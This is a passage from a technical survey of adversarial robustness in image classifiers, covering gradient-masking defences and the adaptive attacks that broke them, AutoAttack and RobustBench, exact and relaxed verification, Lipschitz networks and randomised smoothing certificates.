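Robey, Chamon and colleagues turned this into a training goal in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). Their defender chooses a small fraction ρ of perturbations to disregard and minimises the highest loss over the rest. With ρ = 0 this is the minimax problem, and a larger ρ moves it towards average performance. They argue that requiring robustness to the last few perturbations greatly reduces ordinary accuracy for little benefit.

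Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training method from a lower bound on PR. Their derivation uses the distance between two probability distributions, one concentrated near the original image and one concentrated where the loss is high. The terms that depend on the weights reduce to the average loss under random noise. Because a wrong label implies a loss of at least 0.69, the bound then takes a simple form:

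PR ≥ 1 − E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] / 0.69

where E is the average over the noise. If that average is 0.069, the network labels at least 90% of the noisy versions correctly.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a random search that favours high-loss perturbations, rather than drawing plain noise. They then weight each perturbation by exp(−cL), where L is its loss and c sets how strongly the search favours high losses. With c = 1, two perturbations with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 get normalised weights of 0.88 and 0.12. They describe the result as a scaled form of adversarial training that avoids over-optimising for extreme cases, and report that it consistently improves PR. They also found that the same weights can improve the PR of PGD training.

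The scaling weights exactly cancel the search's bias toward high losses, so with enough samples the method becomes ordinary training on noisy images, which had barely helped against FGSM when Goodfellow's group tried it. With a finite number of samples, the method probably keeps some of the emphasis on difficult perturbations, but the bound does not protect against an attacker who looks for the rare failures.

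Probabilistic robustness therefore suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, provided the assumed distribution resembles the real one. An attacker with the input gradient can choose perturbations that random noise would rarely produce, so the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations is still the relevant quantity for such attacks.

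## From 2017: defences that hid the gradient, and a standard test

In 2017 and 2018, many researchers proposed defences that seemed to stop the strongest known attacks without the extra computation of adversarial training. Nearly all of these defences failed against attacks designed for them. The usual cause was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the input gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation had already failed this way because its inflated logits drove the gradient to zero.

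### Ten detectors

A defender who cannot label adversarial examples correctly might still be able to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three attackers. One did not know that the detector existed, one had its weights, and one knew the method but had to train a copy. Six detectors worked much less well than their designers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. The attacker with the weights defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

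One detector adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to an MNIST classifier. After training on examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 98.5% of new ones. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on the eleven-class network itself, they succeeded on every image, and the average ℓ2 distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

If the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function by giving the eleventh class the logit

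(D(x) + 1) · max z_k

where D(x) is positive when the detector rejects the image. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the eleventh class gets 12 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it gets 4 and the ordinary label stands. Their usual attack on this merged function fooled both networks every time.

The most effective detector used dropout. It ran the network 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off and rejected any image whose predictions varied too much. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the examples made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for this detector also did badly, with 60% of its examples still caught. They traced the failure to their objective, which used probabilities instead of logits. They then averaged the logit-margin loss over many fixed dropout patterns, and 98% of the new examples evaded the detector. The average perturbation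 on CIFAR-10 was five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see it.

Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found that ensembles of weak defences were not significantly harder to attack than their individual members.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven masked the gradient by design, which the paper calls obfuscating it. A network trained on FGSM examples can instead learn to mask its gradient.

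An image has an adversarial example or not depending only on the labels the classifier gives to nearby images. The gradient only helps an attacker find one, so a defence can make the gradient useless while leaving the labels almost unchanged.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some part of the defence has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Rounding is a step function, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. But an attacker who raises a value from 0.53 to 0.56 still changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. If the values are spread evenly and each can change by at most 8/255, the attacker can push about 31% of them over a rounding threshold. Each of those changes by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change is 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore leaves a linear classifier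 with many inputs about as easy to fool.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the troublesome part with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessor g whose output looks like its input, the identity function will do:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

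The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to change the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth replacement for the cleaning step in the forward pass as well as the backward pass was much less effective, and it failed completely against one defence.

Thermometer encoding, a defence of this kind, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow's group had blamed for adversarial examples. Under their own attack, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step of the encoding with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also reduced the accuracy of the encoding combined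 with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%. Adding the encoding had therefore reduced robustness, because the attack used during training was too weak.

With a randomised defence, the gradient from one run is for a version of the network that will probably never occur again. Adversarial examples still exist because some perturbations raise the loss on average over the random choices. The attacker can find them by averaging the gradient over many runs, as Athalye's earlier group did over camera angles for printed objects. If the true derivative for a pixel value is 0.1 and each run adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, one run gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average of 100 runs gives it 84% of the time.

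One such defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with zeros. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed attacks over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

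Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies one factor per pass, and the product of 200 factors is less than a billionth if each is 0.9 and about 190 million if each is 1.1. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. This can remove many perturbations, but not those that lead to an image to which the model assigns high probability. The attacker can use BPDA, treating the loop as the identity in the backward pass, or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. To search this way, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for the loop g, and follows the gradient with respect to z. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9% under BPDA.

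| Defence | Dataset and limit | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patching | ImageNet, ℓ2 | shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | shattered | 5% |
| Randomly dropping units | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | random | 0% |
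| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | vanishing | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | none found | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven gradient-masking defences as completely broken. The exception is Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest one its generator can produce. The team found adversarial examples among the generator's own digits, so a perfect version of the defence would have had no robustness. The real version searches imperfectly and changed even those digits, which disrupted the attack. The two defences that did not mask the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, and the team did not refute their published figures.

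"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five warning signs of a masked gradient. The first is that a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one, and the second is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The third is that an attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images, although it could turn any image into a picture of something else. The fourth is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, and the fifth is that a much larger limit does not raise the success rate. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results, where transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A defence can mask its gradient without showing any of the five signs.

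### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using everything the threat model allows them to know about it. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a classifier on test data, which should happen only after the design is finished.

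Almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to break the specific defence being tested. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although most had withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

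One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks the gradient on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. The designers' strongest black-box test used transferred examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robustness. They instead averaged the gradient at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it.

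Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector that adds noise to the image and rejects it if the logits change too much. Its designers tested an attack that averaged over the noise, but the attack still tried to maximise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. That produced abnormally confident examples, which the detector caught. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation has the opposite fault, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image x_t from another class and imitated its logits:

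minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖₂² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples. When the attack averaged its objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The first adaptive attack had handled the randomness correctly but used the wrong objective.

A third defence combined several generative models, and its output was so noisy that it mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

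Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Their results also make it hard to trust any test by a defence's own designer, who has little reason to try other attacks once one fails.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published a partial answer the following month, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, so their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. They proposed it as a minimum test, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

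Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. Ordinary PGD keeps overshooting the maximum if its steps are too long and never reaches it if they are too short. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far. Auto-PGD did better than the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks when all of them used the cross-entropy loss.

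The first version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as it did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin avoids this but still depends on the scale of the logits. The second version therefore uses a difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form this is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 8, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/7, or −0.71. If they are 800, 300 and 100, it is still −0.71. The denominator also steers the search towards a close contest between two classes. Logits of 8, 7.9 and 7.8 give −0.5, while 8, 7.9 and 1 give −0.014, though the margin is 0.1 in both cases. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs it against nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

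The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful perturbation by approximating the boundary between two classes as flat, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the network's scores. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it never computes a gradient, masking cannot make it fail in the way it can with gradient-based attacks.

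The next table gives the accuracy of five of the networks under each attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry's group, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
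| Atzmon's group, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao's group (k-winners-take-all), CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The network from Atzmon's group had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, but the cross-entropy attack found almost no adversarial examples for it. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, the FAB attack failed on every image, and random search was the most effective attack.

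Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that did not use randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, where the two figures differed by only 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group lost only 3 points and was more robust than several later networks with much higher published figures.

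However, AutoAttack does not always give a close estimate of a defence's true robustness. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left it with 0.16%. The two evaluations used different networks, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench ranks networks using AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues accept only networks that meet three conditions. The input gradient must not be zero over large parts of the input space, the network must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop before producing an output. These rules correspond closely to the three forms of masking, and would have excluded most of the masked defences from ICLR 2018.

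Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test works reliably for the excluded defences, so each would need its own adaptive attack. They accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable tests appear. Failing the entry rules is not evidence that a defence is weak, but a high AutoAttack score is much less reliable for such a defence than for an ordinary network.

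AutoAttack was still the standard test in 2026. Bunzel used RobustBench's 186 networks that year, although the newest dated from 2024.

### The dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to work without adversarial training. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to a single network. Extra classifiers predict the label from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their predictions. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers. In the released code, it then takes the third-highest result for each class, so one or two layers with extreme scores cannot decide the label.

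The reported robust accuracies were 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defence seemed credible because it had held up against AutoAttack, and because altering a blank image to push the network towards "cat" produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defence. They first checked the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. They then trained the defence with its public code and attacked it on 100 test images.

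| Attack, each row adding to the one above from PGD onwards | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while making the examples caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. CrossMax probably masks the gradient because each class's score depends mainly on whichever layer ranks third, and a tiny step can change which layer that is. An average uses every layer and is smoother.

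The first version of this evaluation had an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when perturbations stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and published the figures in the table. They now save the finished images and measure their perturbations with a separate script.

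Fort was right about the error, but the corrected figures do not support the original claim. The 11% accuracy was measured on only 100 images, so its margin of error is about six points, but it is still far below the 44% of Mądry's network. Fort also argued that properly limited perturbations often look meaningful to people, and that the usual measure of robustness may need rethinking. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations looked meaningful and others did not. They did not test the larger networks or the versions with adversarial training, because those were not public.

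### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification also processes the image before classifying it. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise over many small steps. The defence is therefore random and very deep, which makes its gradient hard to compute.

In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed this gradient incorrectly and sampled too few random runs (reviewed in Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). Once they corrected both faults, the robustness collapsed, even when the defender took a majority vote over several runs. A second group, using a method called DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion.

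The measured accuracy of a randomised classifier depends on how its runs are counted. Suppose it labels a given adversarial image correctly in 60% of runs. A test with one run per image would report 60% accuracy on images like this, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times would get at least one wrong label 99.4% of the time. A majority vote over eleven independent runs would be right about 75% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if a stronger attack lowered the share of correct runs to 40%.

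### Automating the adaptive attack

Language models that write and run code might be able to read a defence and design an attack for it, which Tramèr and colleagues said nobody could automate. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues that tested this. The best system broke 75% of the defences written as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code. Part of the difficulty seems to be working with messy research code, and newer models are probably better at that.

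Other tools are designed to detect unreliable results before anyone runs a full attack. Talluri's program, AUTO-ART, contains more than 50 attacks and first runs quick checks for gradient masking. Talluri reports that 92% of the cases it flagged really were masked. Its fast estimate of robustness ranks networks much as AutoAttack does. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is at least 0.81, so the two agree on which network is more robust in at least 90% of pairs. These results are Talluri's own, and an estimate that agrees with AutoAttack will tend to share its errors.

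### Whether designers can overfit a fixed test

Even an honest designer who runs AutoAttack after every change and keeps whatever raises the score is selecting for defences that resist AutoAttack's four attacks. Some changes will make the network more robust, and others will only make those attacks fail. The multi-resolution ensemble shows how far the score can exceed actual robustness, although the ensemble's randomness would have kept it out of RobustBench.

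The evidence is less dramatic for networks that RobustBench accepts. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack gave results within half a point of one another, despite using different objectives. But Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It exploits cases where one term of the logit margin has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. The count does not show how far off AutoAttack was, but this kind of weakness could explain small differences between networks near the top of the ranking.

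Overfitting a defence to AutoAttack can make its score misleadingly high, but any adversarial example that AutoAttack finds is still valid. A fixed test can therefore still be used to reject weak defences, but a high score needs support from an attack that the designer could not have tuned against.

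## From 2017: certificates that no perturbation within the limit succeeds

An attack gives only a lower bound on the highest loss. Proving an image safe requires an upper bound, usually obtained through a lower bound on the correct class's lead, z_y − z_k. If this lead stays above zero for every wrong class k and every allowed perturbation, the label cannot change. From 2017, several groups learned to compute such bounds for image classification networks.

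### Exact verification

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0). A unit is active if its input z is positive and inactive if it is negative. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly find its smallest lead. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and wrote a solver that avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after five repairs to the same unit. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting on about 10% of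 the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLU units and only five inputs. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the solver timed out on the other four.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, scaled exact verification up to small image classifiers. Suppose a unit's input z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0 the unit is always active, and if u is at most 0 it is always inactive. Otherwise it is undecided, and the program needs a variable a that is 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The output h then satisfies

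h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, while the others add none. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a PGD-trained network with 4,804 units had 546 undecided units on average and took 136 seconds per image to check. A network of the same shape, trained to be easy to certify, had 121 undecided units and took 3.5 seconds. A third network had ten times as many units but 312 undecided ones, and took 46 seconds.

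The next table shows how many adversarial examples PGD missed. Each row is a different network trained for its own limit. The error is the share of test images that the network mislabels under some allowed perturbation.

| Dataset and ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Error found by the verifier | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
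| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

Where the last two columns agree, the robust accuracy is exact. Accuracy under PGD was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact value at ε = 0.1 but almost ten points off at ε = 0.4. All these networks were trained for certification. For the PGD-trained network with 4,804 units, the solver had not settled 3% of the images after 20 minutes on each.

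### Interval bounds

The solver needs l and u for every unit, and interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get them. Take a unit with input

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

at the point (0.5, 0.3), where z = 1.2, with ε = 0.1. The smallest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5. So z lies in [0.9, 1.5] and the unit is always active. In general the range is wᵀx + b ± ε‖w‖₁, the same worst case as for a linear classifier.

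These bounds are exact in the first layer but not afterwards. Suppose a second unit has input z′ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which lies in [0.5, 1.1], and the correct class's lead is the first unit's output minus the second's. Interval arithmetic puts the lead between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so it cannot rule out a wrong label. But a lead of −0.2 would require x₁ to be 0.4 for the first unit and 0.6 for the second at the same time, which is impossible. Both units are active, so the lead is 1 − 2x₂. This is always at least 0.2, so the label cannot change. In a deep network, the excess width of the intervals accumulates from layer to layer.

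### Convex relaxation and training on the bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep track of how units depend on one another. They replace each undecided ReLU with the triangle

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

If l = −1 and u = 3, the true output at z = 0 is 0, while the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.75. Allowing a to be a fraction in the mixed-integer constraints gives this same triangle. A linear program can then find the smallest lead over the enlarged set. A positive minimum for every wrong class is a certificate, but a negative one does not show whether a successful perturbation exists. In the two-unit example no unit is undecided, so the relaxation gives the exact minimum of 0.2.

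Solving a linear program for every image and class would take too long, but any permitted solution to the program's dual, a maximisation problem, gives a valid lower bound on the lead. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. This pass multiplies the signal at an undecided unit by u/(u − l), where ordinary backpropagation uses 0 or 1. The bound contains a penalty for each undecided unit and the term −ε‖ν‖₁, where ν is the vector that arrives at the pixels. The method computes l and u in the same way, one layer at a time.

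The defender can train the network by using gradient descent to minimise this bound. It is an upper bound on the inner maximum of the minimax problem, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the method produced a network with a proven error below 5.8%, compared with 35% for a concurrent method limited to two-layer networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that a network of this kind had an exact error of 4.38%, while the relaxation's bound was 5.82%.

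The relaxation is much looser for networks that were not trained with it. On small MNIST networks, the best certified distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Training on the bound reduces the number of undecided units, which makes the network easier to analyse but limits what it can compute. The CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 in the table mislabelled 73% of clean images. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that even plain interval bounds can work for training, because the network learns weights for which the intervals are tight.

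### Lipschitz networks

A still cheaper certificate uses the Lipschitz bound that Szegedy's group computed in 2013. If the logits can move by at most L‖δ‖₂, the lead of one class over another can change by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The label is therefore safe within an ℓ2 radius of

lead / (√2·L)

With AlexNet's bound of about 793,000, a lead of 10 would certify a radius of 0.000009. Designers now build every layer to have a bound of 1, so the product of the bounds is also 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways to do this. One way is to compute each weight matrix as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The result is orthogonal for any θ, so multiplying a vector by it never changes the vector's length.

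A network with a fixed Lipschitz bound L cannot increase the lead of its top logit over the next by scaling up the logits, so the loss has to reward a large lead. In one comparison around a CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

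### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods had worked on full-size ImageNet networks by 2019. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified a different classifier built from the network. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved the first guarantee for such a classifier, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest one possible. If f gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g keeps its label for every perturbation with

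‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

To see why this holds for any base classifier, imagine that an adversary designs f. It must label 90% of the noisy copies of x "cat", and the adversary wants as few "cat" labels as possible once the image has moved by δ. The remaining 10% does most damage where the shifted noise is densest relative to the original noise, which is furthest along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with 10% of the original noise beyond it. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. After a shift of length ‖δ‖₂, the share of "cat" labels is still at least

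Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A shift of 0.5 leaves at least 61%, and the share can fall to one half only at 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
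4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on p is about 0.90 and the radius is about 0.64. The number of samples also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only 3.8σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

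The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. The next table gives their ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Training on random noise alone gives little protection against chosen perturbations. Smoothing also adds noise at test time and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, which turns resistance to random noise into a guarantee against chosen perturbations.

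### Why smoothing loses so much under the ℓ∞ norm

A perturbation that changes each of the d pixel values by r has an ℓ2 norm of r√d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/√3,072 = 0.0116 on CIFAR-10, or about 3/255. On ImageNet, the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.64/388, less than half a brightness step. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975.

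No proof that uses only p can avoid the loss. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than σΦ⁻¹(p), there is a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed label the perturbation changes. Any ℓ∞ limit larger than the certified one includes such perturbations at its corners.

Other kinds of noise do not help either. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each pixel value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in the same year that for noise to certify a fixed ℓ∞ limit for every base classifier, its variance in almost every pixel value must grow in proportion to d. For ImageNet at 4/255 and p = 0.9, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.8, nearly five times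 the range from black to white.

These results have two qualifications. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels average it out. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction but no new detail, √d grows fourfold, but σ can too, so the ℓ∞ radius can stay the same. The proofs also assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under one noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a second distribution to get more information about the base classifier.

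### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a classifier is both correct and provably robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached about 40% in 2022 with a Lipschitz network, and Altstidl and colleagues raised this to about 42% in 2024 by training on generated images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still ranks Lipschitz methods first at this limit. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network keeps 74% accuracy under attack.

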